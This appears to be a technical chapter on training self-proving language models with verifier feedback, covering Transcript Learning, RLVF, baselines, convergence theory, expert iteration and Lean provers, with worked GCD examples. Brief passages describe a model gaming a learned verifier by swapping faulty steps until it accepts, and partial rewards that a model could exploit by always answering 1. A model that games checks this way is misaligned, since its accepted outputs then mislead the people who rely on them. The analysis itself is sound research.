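Whether annotation is worthwhile depends on what else the user could run. To illustrate with invented acceptance rates, suppose V accepts 60% of bare proofs, which take m units of compute each, and 90% of annotated proofs with T = 3, which take 4m each. If the user runs the honest prover after each rejection, using h units, annotation adds 3m per input and saves 0.3h on average, so it is worthwhile only if m is below 0.1h. A user without an honest prover may accept a much larger increase in compute.

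The annotator needs about as much computation as the honest prover because it has to run the same algorithm. If the honest prover produces the transcripts, it can save its intermediate results. Old proofs whose prover is no longer available usually lack these results, so someone has to reconstruct them.

Backward generation also produces proofs without the steps that lead to them. For the prime 337, the annotator can add trial division, dividing 336 by 2 four times to get 21, then dividing by 3 to get 7. For numbers that nobody can factor efficiently, the annotator could only add steps that check the factors, which would not teach the model how to find them.

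### A larger bound and a better model

In the convergence theorem, the sufficient number of transcripts grows with C², where C is the number of prover tokens. Annotation with T = 3 raises C from 9 to 36, so the sufficient number becomes 16 times as large. Yet in the GCD experiments, annotation raised Verifiability from 60.3% to 96.0% with the same number of training iterations.

These findings are consistent because the theorem gives only an upper bound. The comparison also holds everything except C fixed. The theorem assumes that some parameters θ\* with norm below B_Norm reproduce almost all transcripts. An eight-layer network may need very large parameters to do this for bare proofs, or may be unable to do it at all. Smaller parameters may be enough for annotated proofs, because each token is easier to compute from the preceding text.

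The bound therefore falls if annotation reduces the product B_Norm · B_Lip by a factor of more than 1 + T, which is four in the example. Without estimates of these quantities, a designer can't use the theorem to decide how many steps to include. The best way to choose T is to train models with several cutoffs and measure their Verifiability.

Longer transcripts worsen the vanishing weight in Algorithm 1. For 36 tokens, the weight starts at about 10⁻⁸⁴, which makes starting with cross-entropy more important.

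A longer transcript also weakens the guarantee from a given average loss per token. At 0.01 per token, the lower bound on Verifiability falls from about 91% for nine tokens to about 70% for 36. The copied numbers lower the average without improving the proofs, so the average can be low even when the loss on the coefficients is high. The learner should report the loss on the coefficient tokens separately.

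### Process and outcome supervision

Amit and colleagues count Transcript Learning as process supervision even without annotations, because they treat the interaction with the verifier V as the process. They take the term "process supervision" from Uesato and colleagues (2022).

For the GCD, however, the interaction is a single message that contains the result of a longer computation. A bare transcript gives the model this result but not the steps that produce it. If "process" means the Euclidean algorithm, training on bare transcripts is outcome supervision, and it becomes process supervision only when the transcripts are annotated with the algorithm's steps. This matters when applying the theory of learning from intermediate steps, because bare GCD transcripts contain none of those steps.

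Amit and colleagues cite an experiment by Lightman and colleagues (2024) in which process supervision gave better results than outcome supervision on the MATH problem set. The 2025 and 2026 theorems described above show that this advantage depends on what is being learned. Steps help most when repeating a simple rule many times produces the answer and a learner can't efficiently work out the rule from answers alone. For some classes, the number of examples needed hardly grows with the length of the chain even without the steps, so showing the steps saves few examples.

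Outcome supervision has an advantage when several routes lead to a valid proof. In the example, one can divide 78 by 14 and round up to get 78 = 6 · 14 − 6. The remaining steps, 14 = 2 · 6 + 2 and 6 = 3 · 2, lead to the same answer and the same coefficients, −11 and 13, with four divisions instead of five. Training the model to imitate the annotations penalises it for writing 6 as the second quotient, whereas training on V's decision would reward this route because V would accept the resulting proof.

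The theorems don't capture this advantage, because they assume one correct output per input. Hanneke and colleagues point out that a task with several valid proofs needs a different measure of error. Outcome supervision is also the only option when nobody can supply the steps. The GCD results therefore support annotation for tasks with a known, efficient algorithm, but they are weak evidence about tasks where experts disagree about how to proceed.

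### V does not check the steps

The extractor removes the steps before V checks the proof, so the model can make an error in the steps and still give a valid proof. For example, it might write 15 instead of 14 in step 3 and still finish with −11 and 13. V correctly accepts this proof because the coefficients prove that the answer is 2, but its acceptance doesn't show that the steps are correct. A user therefore shouldn't treat them as a verified explanation of the answer.

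The learner can check the steps during testing. For GCDs, this takes only a few lines of code that apply the rules for r, s and q. If the steps are correct but the coefficients are wrong, the model probably has too much left to compute after the last step, and a larger T should help. If the steps contain errors, the model needs more training on them first.

Checking is much harder when the steps are in ordinary language. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study how to learn a verifier that reads a chain of reasoning and reports the first faulty step. From a finite set H of candidate verifiers, the learner picks one that makes no mistakes on labelled chains. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new chains from the same source is at most ε if the number of labelled chains is at least

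(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,700 chains.

Such a verifier is unsafe to optimise against. If a model learns which step failed, it can keep replacing that step until the verifier accepts. The final chain may look nothing like the training data, so the error rate no longer applies.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, which is to accept no faulty chain on most problems. If each problem has only a few correct chains and the learner sees all of them, the number of problems it needs still grows with ln|H|. But if there are many correct chains and the learner sees one at random, the number can grow in proportion to |H|. For a million candidates, ignoring other factors, that is about 14 problems versus a million.

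Even this stronger guarantee can fail completely on a small share of problems, whereas the soundness of a hand-written V holds on every input. A self-proving model can therefore write its intermediate steps in any form that helps it, including one that nobody knows how to check.

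## Reinforcement learning from the verifier's decision

Transcript Learning depends on proofs from another source. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model writes its own attempts, and training reinforces those that V accepts.

### Algorithm 2

The learner chooses a learning rate λ and a number of iterations N, and starts from the parameters θ₀ of an existing model. RLVF, which is Algorithm 2 in the paper by Amit and colleagues, then runs as follows:

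1. Draw an input x from μ.
2. Let the model write an answer y.
3. In each of the R rounds, run V's code to draw the next question, add it to the text, and let the model write a reply.
4. Run V's decision on the finished transcript. If V rejects, leave the parameters unchanged.
5. If V accepts, compute d_s, the gradient of the log-probability, for each token that the model wrote. Then update θ ← θ + λ · Σ d_s.
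6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until N iterations are complete, then output the average of the parameters.

Suppose the model receives the inputs 212 and 159 and writes the answer 53 and the coefficients 4 and −5. V accepts because 4 · 212 − 5 · 159 = 53, and the learner takes a step that makes this nine-token sequence more likely. If the model writes 4 and −4 instead, the sum is 212, V rejects, and the learner moves on to the next input.

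The sum in step 5 includes the answer's tokens but not those of V's questions. The published pseudocode computes d_s only for the replies, but its sum starts at round 0, the answer. If the model also writes intermediate steps, the sum includes their tokens too.

The learner uses only inputs and V's code, so it needs neither correct answers nor an honest prover. It can also wait for V's decision before computing gradients. Amit and colleagues point out that this saves time, because a backward pass takes more computation than a forward pass.

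### The update estimates the gradient of Verifiability

Fix an input x, and let p(x) be the probability that V accepts the model's attempt. It is a sum over all the transcripts π that V accepts:

p(x) = Σ Pr[π]

The sum is finite because V runs for a limited time and can read only finitely many transcripts. Each Pr[π] is the probability of V's questions multiplied by the probability of the model's tokens. Only the model's tokens depend on θ, so the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p from Transcript Learning gives

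∇Pr[π] = Pr[π] · Σ d_s.

Adding this up over the accepted transcripts gives

∇p(x) = Σ Pr[π] · (Σ d_s) = E[ Acc · Σ d_s ],

where Acc is 1 if V accepts and 0 if V rejects. The last step holds because the model, in its interaction with V, produces each transcript π with probability exactly Pr[π]. Averaging over x gives the lemma:

∇ver(θ) = E[ Acc · Σ d_s ]

The right-hand side is the average update of Algorithm 2, apart from the learning rate. RLVF therefore follows the gradient of Verifiability itself, whereas Transcript Learning follows the gradient of a lower bound on it.

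The proof in the paper's appendix has ∇d_s where the lemma correctly has d_s. Since d_s is already a gradient, ∇d_s would be a matrix of second derivatives, which cannot serve as an update direction for the parameters.

Transcript Learning (Algorithm 1) multiplies each update by the probability of the whole transcript. RLVF (Algorithm 2) omits this factor because it samples transcripts from the model, so likely transcripts already appear more often. In Zhao and Kang's lecture notes, the learner applies the Transcript Learning update to its accepted attempts. If this is implemented as written, it counts the probability twice. The average update is then the gradient of half the sum of the *squared* probabilities of accepted transcripts, which favours proofs the model already produces often.

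Discarding rejected attempts can distort imitation, but it does not distort RLVF. In the earlier example with two scrambled systems of equations, the prover always replied "the first", and a model that imitated its accepted transcripts learned to do the same. Now suppose a model cannot tell the systems apart and replies "the first" 90% of the time. V accepts "the first" in 45% of all attempts and "the second" in 5%. But the gradient of the log-probability is nine times as large for the rarer reply and points the opposite way, so the updates cancel on average. This is the correct result, because V accepts such a model's replies half the time, however often the model replies "the first".

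The lemma requires the learner to sample from the model's own probabilities. If the learner always picks the most likely token, or sharpens the probabilities before sampling, the sampling frequencies no longer match Pr[π].

### Policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1

In reinforcement learning, a policy gradient method estimates the gradient of the expected reward from sampled attempts. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, multiplies the gradient of an attempt's log-probability by its reward. *ARCA* (2026), a paper on training language models with a verifier's reward, writes the estimate for a reward R as

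R · Σ ∇log(probability of each token).

If R is Acc, this is the RLVF update. Amit and colleagues also make this connection and cite Sutton and colleagues (1999), whom *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also credits with the policy gradient theorem. Multiplying by a reward of 0 or 1 only determines whether the learner updates.

### An example with three proofs

RLVF and imitation differ when an input has several valid proofs. Suppose the model chooses among three proofs using scores u₁, u₂ and u₃, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

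pᵢ = e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + e^(u₃))

The gradient of log pᵢ is 1 − pᵢ for the proof's own score and −pⱼ for each other score.

| Proof | V's decision | Probability | Gradient of the log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) |
| 2 | Accept | 0.3 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) |
| 3 | Accept | 0.2 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) |

The average RLVF update adds up the accepted rows, each multiplied by its probability:

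0.3 · (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) + 0.2 · (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) = (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10)

If the transcript generator always returns proof 2, the update of Algorithm 1 is

0.3 · (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) = (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06).

RLVF raises the scores of both valid proofs, while imitation lowers the score of proof 3 even though V would accept it. With λ = 1, one average RLVF step raises Verifiability from 0.5 to about 0.594, and one imitation step raises it to about 0.565. Part of this difference arises because the RLVF step is longer. For very small steps of equal length, imitation raises Verifiability about 77% as fast as RLVF does.

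Both methods can eventually bring Verifiability close to 1 in this example, but RLVF does not need a canonical proof for each input. Mixed proofs also put a ceiling on the agreement but not on RLVF's objective.

A single RLVF update can still lower the score of a valid proof. If the model writes proof 2, the update is (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2), which lowers the score of proof 3. Only the average update over many attempts raises the scores of both proofs 2 and 3.

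### The cold start

A model that V almost never accepts learns almost nothing from RLVF. Suppose its Verifiability is one in a million and the learner samples 2,048 attempts per batch, as Amit and colleagues did. The probability that a batch contains at least one accepted attempt is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 0.2%.

On average, the learner has to run about 490 batches to find one accepted attempt, and it makes no updates in the others.

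An untrained model that gives every token in a vocabulary of 210 the same probability proves that GCD(212, 159) = 53 with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹, even counting every valid pair of coefficients. The learner would need more than 10¹⁵ batches to get one success.

The vanishing weight in Algorithm 1 has the same cause. Suppose V asks no questions and accepts only one proof per input, and the generator supplies that proof. The agreement then equals Verifiability, so both algorithms have the same average update. If the model writes the proof with probability 10⁻⁶, Algorithm 1 takes a millionth of a full step on every transcript, while Algorithm 2 takes a full step on average once in a million attempts. Cross-entropy training avoids such small or rare updates because it takes a full step on every transcript.

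Amit and colleagues therefore recommend starting with imitation, using Transcript Learning to produce a base model whose Verifiability is clearly above zero and then RLVF to increase it. They describe this as an adaptation of a method by Nair and colleagues (2018), who used demonstrations to help reinforcement learning when rewards are rare. If the base model has a Verifiability of 40%, a batch of 2,048 attempts contains about 820 accepted ones. In the GCD experiments of Amit and colleagues, RLVF raised the Verifiability of a base model from somewhat under 50% to nearly 80%.

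During RLVF, a base model learns most from inputs on which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so its Verifiability alone does not show whether it is a good starting point. In the earlier example, the specialist reproduces nine of ten proofs with certainty and the tenth with probability 10⁻²⁰, while the generalist reproduces each with probability 0.5. If these are the only valid proofs, the specialist has the higher Verifiability, but RLVF can hardly improve it, whereas the generalist can improve on every input. This is another reason to train the base model with cross-entropy, which favours the generalist.

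When transcripts are scarce, the learner can start with easier inputs, such as GCDs of small numbers. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) similarly tunes task difficulty to address rare rewards in reasoning tasks. Starting with easier inputs changes the input distribution, so the learner should return to μ before training ends and measure Verifiability there.

### Noise and baselines

The size of the average update depends on how often the model succeeds. For one input with acceptance probability p, let m₊ be the average of Σ d_s over accepted attempts and m₋ its average over rejected attempts. The probabilities of all attempts add up to 1, so the average of Σ d_s over all attempts is zero:

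p · m₊ + (1 − p) · m₋ = 0

Substituting this into ∇p = p · m₊ gives

∇p = p(1 − p) · (m₊ − m₋).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, it is about 25 times smaller.

Individual updates scatter widely around this average. A common way to reduce the scatter is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, which changes the update to

(Acc − b) · Σ d_s.

This leaves the average unchanged because b multiplies a quantity whose average is zero. The baseline may depend on the input or the earlier text, but not on the tokens whose gradients it multiplies.

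In the three-proof example, take b = 0.5, the model's Verifiability. The updates become

- (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10) after proof 1, which V rejects,
- (−0.25, 0.35, −0.10) after proof 2,
- (−0.25, −0.15, 0.40) after proof 3.

The average update is still (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10), but the variance (the average squared distance from this mean) falls from 0.335 to 0.060. The learner now also learns from rejected attempts. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* interprets policy gradient methods as making actions with above-average expected rewards more likely and those with below-average expected rewards less likely.

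A baseline helps little at the cold start. If Σ d_s has about the same length for every attempt, subtracting p multiplies the average squared length of the update by 1 − p, which is a reduction of 1% at p = 0.01 and 90% at p = 0.9. If the length varies, a baseline can increase the variance. For example, if the model has only one valid and one invalid proof, each with its own score, and p = 0.9, subtracting 0.9 makes the variance 64 times as large, because the rare invalid proof has a much longer gradient than the common valid one.

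Algorithm 2 has no baseline. Adding one also means computing gradients for rejected attempts, so the learner loses the saving on backward passes.

The learner has to estimate the baseline. *ARCA* uses the average reward of K attempts on the same input. Including each attempt's own reward in this average multiplies the expected update by (K − 1)/K but doesn't change its direction. Leaving that reward out avoids the scaling.

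Many methods also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for a reward of 0 or 1 is √(p(1 − p)). *Goldilocks RL* analyses this version. The average update for an input becomes

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)) · (m₊ − m₋).

Compared with Algorithm 2, this gives an input with p = 0.01 about five times as much weight relative to one with p = 0.5. The learner then follows the gradient of the average of 2 · arcsin √p(x) rather than the gradient of Verifiability, so inputs where the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds get more emphasis. Neither version helps if V rejects all K attempts, because every reward then equals the average and all updates are zero.

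### One bit for many replies

RLVF multiplies the gradients of all tokens by the same bit. Amit and colleagues compare this with the problem of exploration under sparse rewards in reinforcement learning.

Suppose an interaction has ten rounds, a single bad reply leads to rejection, and the model replies well in each round with probability 0.5. V then accepts one attempt in 1,024. Even if the first reply is good, V accepts only one in 512, because the other nine replies must also be good. If V gave feedback on each reply separately, the learner would receive a success signal in half of all rounds.

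The problem changes when the model is already good. With a 95% success rate per round, V accepts about 60% of attempts, and a rejected attempt contains on average only 1.25 bad replies out of ten. If the learner uses a baseline of 0.6, it still lowers the probability of all ten replies. These errors average out over many attempts, because V accepts 63% of attempts in which a given reply is good and none in which it is bad. But the average reward for a good reply is only 0.03 above the baseline, and this small difference is hard to detect when each reward is 0 or 1.

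In some protocols, the learner can tell from V's code before the last round that V will reject, and can stop the attempt then. Algorithm 2 makes no update after a rejection, so this saves computation without affecting training. If the learner uses a baseline, it should leave out replies after the failure, since they could not have changed the outcome.

Rewarding partial success as well would change what the model learns. The GCD verifier makes three checks, so the reward could be a third of a point for each check passed. The answer 1 divides every pair of inputs, so a model that always answers 1 would score two thirds of a point without computing anything. A correct answer with an invalid proof would score the same, so training would do little to favor correct answers over 1 until the model could also prove them. V would still reject the invalid proofs, so higher scores would not mean higher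 Verifiability.

The soundness error s also matters during training. With the scrambled equations, a model that falsely claims the systems differ can get an average reward of 1/2 from a single run, but only about 0.001 from ten. However, a model that recognises the right system 75% of the time passes all ten runs in only 5.6% of attempts, which makes the cold start worse. One solution is to start with few runs and add more as the model improves.

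### What the gradient lemma does not prove

The lemma shows that the updates point in the right direction on average, but it does not establish how many attempts the learner needs or whether it reaches high Verifiability. Amit and colleagues prove no convergence theorem for RLVF, and they note that convergence bounds for policy gradient methods are a difficult and active area of research.

Standard results about gradient methods give only a partial guarantee. If ver(θ) is smooth and the learning rate is small enough, stochastic gradient ascent reaches parameters where the gradient is close to zero. But the gradient is also close to zero at an untrained model that V almost never accepts, so the guarantee can hold even if training never gets past the cold start.

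The assumptions of the convergence theorem for Transcript Learning would give a stronger result, which is not in the paper. Suppose ver(θ) is concave on a ball around θ₀ that contains parameters θ\* with ver(θ\*) ≥ 1 − ε/2, at distance D from θ₀. The RLVF update has the right average and a length of at most C · B_Lip, so the earlier proof carries over if the learner projects the parameters back onto the ball after each update. The expected Verifiability is then at least 1 − ε after

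N ≥ 4C² · D² · B_Lip² / ε²

attempts. Unlike the theorem for Transcript Learning, this version works when the inputs have several valid proofs, because θ\* needs high Verifiability rather than high agreement.

However, concavity, which neural networks generally violate anyway, again rules out the difficult case. By the same argument as before, it forces the base model to satisfy

ver(θ₀) ≥ ver(θ\*) / (1 + C · D · B_Lip).

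With the numbers from the earlier example and D = 10, the base model must already have a Verifiability of about 0.9%.

### Convergence results for 0 or 1 rewards

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study policy gradient methods with a reward of 0 or 1, mostly motivated by language models. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) examines how the direction and size of the updates determine whether training converges or becomes unstable. It covers REINFORCE and requires only mild regularity conditions, so its setting is close to RLVF. Two other analyses give explicit formulas that show the role of the base model.

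Mroueh (2025) analyses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy gradient method, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. GRPO samples a group of attempts for each input, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts an attempt with probability p, an accepted attempt therefore has weight √((1 − p)/p) and a rejected one has weight −√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.1, these weights are 3 and −1/3. GRPO also penalizes moving away from the base model, with strength κ.

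Mroueh assumes that each iteration finds the best possible policy under this objective. The acceptance probability for an input then follows the recursion

pₙ = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp( −1 / (κ · √(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + c)) ) ),

where p₀ is the base model's acceptance probability and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For p₀ = 0.1, κ = 1 and a negligible c, the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.76, 0.53 and 0.45, then stays at about 0.45.

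Mroueh proves that if p₀ is strictly between 0 and 1, any value at which the recursion settles is higher than p₀. If p₀ = 0, the probability stays at 0. He proves convergence only from starting points near such a settling value, and the recursion can also oscillate. For example, with κ = 5, p₀ = 0.001 and c = 10⁻⁵, the probability jumps to about 0.35 and then falls back to about 0.0015.

In his experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters trained for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate quickly approached 100% on some questions and oscillated on others. It hardly changed on questions where it started at 0%.

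This theory covers RLVF only partly. Algorithm 2 has no penalty, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and takes small gradient steps instead of finding the best policy. The theory also leaves out the sampling problem that causes the cold start. With p₀ = 10⁻⁶, κ = 1 and c = 10⁻⁵, the recursion predicts an acceptance probability of almost 1 after one iteration. In practice, 99.998% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no accepted attempt, leaving nothing to reinforce. Mroueh shows that a trained model stays close to the prediction if its total error is small, but here that error would be large.

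The cold start is central to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026). The paper studies an autoregressive model in which only the last, linear layer learns, and each input has one correct response of N tokens from a vocabulary of size k. Some choice of parameters scores the correct next token higher than any other by at least a margin γ. As in RLVF, the update is the reward multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability, with no baseline.

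Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α on all but a fraction ε of inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error then falls to ε after

1 / (α · γ² · ε)

updates. Everything else being equal, raising α from 10⁻⁶ to 0.4 reduces this number by a factor of 400,000. This is the clearest theoretical support for starting with imitation.

Retrying on the same input can reduce the number of calls to V. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also analyse a learner that makes up to about 1/α attempts per input and stops at the first success. It needs about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² calls. For α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,100/γ² calls instead of 100,000/γ².

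They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns only from the base model and the final reward needs a number of verifier calls that grows exponentially with N to do much better on inputs outside the base model's reach. So if the base model was trained by imitation, reinforcement learning may not reduce its error much further. In measurements on 500 mathematics problems, a language model after further training had higher success probabilities than its base version on most problems, but both failed completely on the hardest ones.

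This result describes the worst case, so it is consistent with the improvement in the GCD experiments. In those experiments, the base model already succeeded on a large share of inputs, and a transformer can apply what it learns from one pair of integers to another.

Rewarding partial responses removes the exponential growth in the number of calls. If a checker can determine after each token whether the response so far is correct, about (Nk + 1/ε)/γ² calls are enough. For N = 9 tokens and a vocabulary of k = 210, Nk is 1,890, while kᴺ is about 8 · 10²⁰. But for GCD coefficients, such a checker would need access to the correct proof, and a learner with that access could use Transcript Learning instead.

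The theorem also differs from RLVF in how the model samples its attempts. Its main version draws half of them from the fixed base model and half uniformly at random, without correcting for the difference from the current model. On average, these updates perform gradient ascent on a weighted log-likelihood of the correct responses, which is concave in the parameters of a linear model, so convergence is much easier to prove than for Verifiability itself. In an appendix, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu sample from the current model, as RLVF does, and find similar behaviour with a slower proven rate. The theorem does not cover a transformer that trains all its layers and has several valid proofs per input.

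Before starting RLVF, a learner can check the most important condition by sampling, say, 50 attempts from the base model on each of several hundred inputs. If V accepts none of the 50 attempts on an input, the model's acceptance probability on that input is probably below 6%. If this happens on a large share of the inputs, more imitation or adding intermediate steps to the transcripts would probably help more than starting reinforcement learning.

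## Expert iteration on the model's own accepted attempts

Algorithm 2 takes one gradient step on each accepted attempt and then discards it. Expert iteration stores the accepted attempts and trains on them as if they came from a transcript generator. One round runs as follows:

1. For each of many inputs, let the current model write K attempts.
2. Run V on every attempt and keep those it accepts.
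3. Train a model to imitate the kept attempts, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
4. Start the next round with the new model.

In his 2026 lecture, Paradise describes RLVF as repeating three steps: generate a batch of transcripts, keep the accepted ones, and update the parameters towards them.

The term "expert iteration" comes from Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), who trained a neural network to imitate an expert, in their case a tree search guided by the network itself. Later work on language models replaces the search with a check on finished attempts. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) summarises two of these methods. STaR (2022) repeatedly trains a model on its own rationales, keeping only the ones that led to correct answers. ReST-EM (2023) runs a few rounds of sampling, filtering by a yes-or-no check, and fine-tuning.

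### One gradient step or many

Suppose the learner samples B attempts, each on a fresh input from μ, and takes a single gradient step on the accepted ones. Summing their gradients and dividing by B gives the RLVF update averaged over the batch. Fine-tuning software usually divides by the number of accepted attempts instead. In a large batch, this makes the step about 1/ver(θ) times as long, or 2.5 times at a Verifiability of 40%, but doesn't change its direction.

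After that step the model has changed, so the stored attempts are no longer samples from it. They still provide a lower bound on Verifiability. Let θₖ be the parameters that produced the attempts, and let Lₖ(θ) be the expected cross-entropy of the model with parameters θ on accepted attempts from θₖ. An accepted transcript π for input x appears among the stored attempts with probability μ(x) · Prₖ[π] / ver(θₖ), where Prₖ is the probability under θₖ. Therefore

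ver(θ) = ver(θₖ) · E[ Pr_θ[π] / Prₖ[π] ],

where the average is over stored attempts. The probabilities of V's questions cancel in the ratio. Jensen's inequality then gives

ver(θ) ≥ ver(θₖ) · e^(Lₖ(θₖ) − Lₖ(θ)).

At θ = θₖ the two sides are equal and have the same gradient, so the first step matches RLVF. Later steps increase the value of the same bound until the learner samples new attempts. Expectation-maximisation alternates between constructing such a bound and maximising it. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes policy gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 as a form of expectation-maximisation.

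In the earlier example with three proofs, V rejects the first, which has probability 0.5, and accepts the others, which have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. The stored attempts therefore contain the two accepted proofs in the ratio 3 to 2. A model that fits them perfectly writes these proofs with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so its Verifiability is 1 after one round. A real model needs more rounds because it also has to prove answers for inputs on which it had no accepted attempts.

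The bound uses the expected loss. A model can lower its loss on stored attempts by memorising them, so the learner should estimate the expected loss on accepted attempts held out from training. If this held-out loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8 per transcript, the bound implies that Verifiability has risen by a factor of at least e^0.2, or about 1.22. Once the held-out loss stops falling, more training on the same attempts is unlikely to help, and the learner should sample new ones.

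### Keeping one accepted attempt per input

Some learners keep only one accepted attempt per input, which changes the goal of training. Suppose the learner samples attempts on x until V accepts one, then takes a gradient step on that attempt. The average update for x is m₊, the average of Σ d_s over accepted attempts. Since ∇p = p · m₊,

m₊ = ∇p(x) / p(x) = ∇log p(x).

Averaged over inputs, the update follows the gradient of E[ log p(x) ] instead of the gradient of the Verifiability, E[ p(x) ]. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives this result for rejection sampling, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes E[ log p(x) ] as a training goal.

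The logarithm gives more weight to hard inputs. RLVF weights ∇p(x) equally on every input, while the new update weights it by 1/p(x). If V accepts 90% of attempts on one input and 10% on another, the weights are about 1.1 and 10, so the hard input's gradient gets nine times the weight of the easy one's.

In practice the learner stops after K attempts, even if V has accepted none. The weight is then (1 − (1 − p)ᴷ) / p, which is at most K.

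| Acceptance probability p | Weight with K = 1 | Weight with K = 16 | Weight when sampling until success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 15.9 | 1,000 |

As the number of attempts grows, the goal therefore moves gradually from average Verifiability towards the average logarithm. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this in terms of pass@k, the probability that V accepts at least one of k attempts. The gradient of log p is the sum, over all k, of the gradient of pass@k divided by k. With a limit of K attempts, the sum stops at k = K.

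As with the specialist and the generalist, the better goal depends on whether users can retry. The learner should keep one accepted attempt per input if they can, and all accepted attempts if they can't. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, however, finds no clear rigorous justification for the logarithm when several answers are correct.

Unless s = 0, long searches carry the same risk as a user's retries. If we sample until V accepts, V could eventually accept a false proof, which would then enter the training data with a large weight. Rerunning V on the kept answers with fresh coin tosses removes most of these false proofs.

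### Theorem provers

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or model usually writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics. The proof assistant expands the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small core program checks each step against fixed rules. The program accepts the proof only if the steps establish the stated theorem.

Lean is therefore a non-interactive verifier, with a soundness error of zero if its core program has no bugs. Amit and colleagues note that models trained to write Lean proofs fit their definition of self-proving models. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, though. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved eight problems from a university competition benchmark but had to drop one because its formal statement was wrong.

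Lin and colleagues credit Polu and colleagues (2022) with first applying expert iteration to theorem proving. That method alternated between attempting unsolved theorems and training on the newly found proofs.

Goedel-Prover, which set a record among open-source provers in early 2025, was trained with this cycle at scale. In the first round, another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, wrote 16 candidate proofs for each statement. Lin and colleagues randomly chose one accepted proof per statement and trained a base model on the chosen proofs. This first round is Transcript Learning on another model's proofs, so it avoids the cold start. In later rounds, the newest prover attempted the statements, and they trained the same base model again on all the proofs collected so far.

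For each round, the table gives the number of statements in Lean Workbook, a fixed collection of 140,000, that had a proof in the training data. It also gives the number of other statements available, which language models had translated from ordinary mathematical problems.

| Round | Other statements | Lean Workbook statements solved | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 | 20,600 | |
| 2 | 270,000 | 23,000 | 2,400 |
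| 3 | 270,000 | 24,400 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 882,000 | 25,400 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 882,000 | 27,000 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 882,000 | 27,800 | 800 |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 28,800 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 1,640,000 | 29,700 | 900 |
| 9 | 1,640,000 | 30,300 | 600 |

The gains shrink but don't stop. They don't cleanly measure what each round of training adds, though. The counts are cumulative, so another 16 attempts per statement would have raised them somewhat even without training. The supply of other statements also grew almost twelvefold, and Lin and colleagues found in a separate experiment that more statements make a better prover.

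A test on new problems is better evidence. On miniF2F, a benchmark of school and competition mathematics, the eighth-round prover solved 57.6% of problems within 32 attempts each, compared with 50.0% for the prover that wrote the first proofs.

*OptProver* (2026) also reports its largest improvement in the first round and smaller ones afterwards, as the remaining problems get harder. *MPS-Prover* (2025) reports 26 rounds, which yielded proofs of more than 30,000 theorems. Because that prover writes one step at a time, the proofs supplied about six million training examples.

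### Choosing what to store

Sampling and checking can take much more computation than training. In each round, Goedel-Prover needed about 384 GPU-hours to write proofs for 1.78 million statements and 80,000 CPU-hours to check them, or roughly ten seconds per proof. One pass of training over the kept proofs took only 48 GPU-hours. In such cases, it makes sense to take many gradient steps on each stored proof. Checking a GCD proof takes almost no computation, so there is less reason to reuse old attempts.

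The number of attempts per input, K, determines which inputs the model can learn from. If each attempt is accepted with probability p, then with K = 16 the model produces at least one accepted attempt 81% of the time when p = 0.1, but only 15% of the time when p = 0.01. More attempts add little on inputs the model nearly always solves. *REAL-Prover* (2025) therefore runs each new model on the statements that the previous one could not prove.

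Each round can start from the base model or continue from the latest one. Lin and colleagues restarted every time, while Chaudhry continued from the latest model. Continuing takes less training, but the model may forget earlier proofs if the new batch doesn't contain them. Restarting on the full collection keeps them in the data. The lower bound holds either way, since it depends on which model wrote the attempts and not on where training starts. But mixing in proofs from older models departs from the bound's assumptions, because those proofs follow a different distribution.

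Removing duplicates also changes the proportions of proofs in the training data. Suppose a model proves that GCD(212, 159) = 53 with (1, −1) in 15 attempts and with (4, −5) in one. After duplicates are removed, both proofs count equally. This protects rare proofs, but the update no longer estimates the gradient of Verifiability. Imitation also works better with one canonical proof per input.

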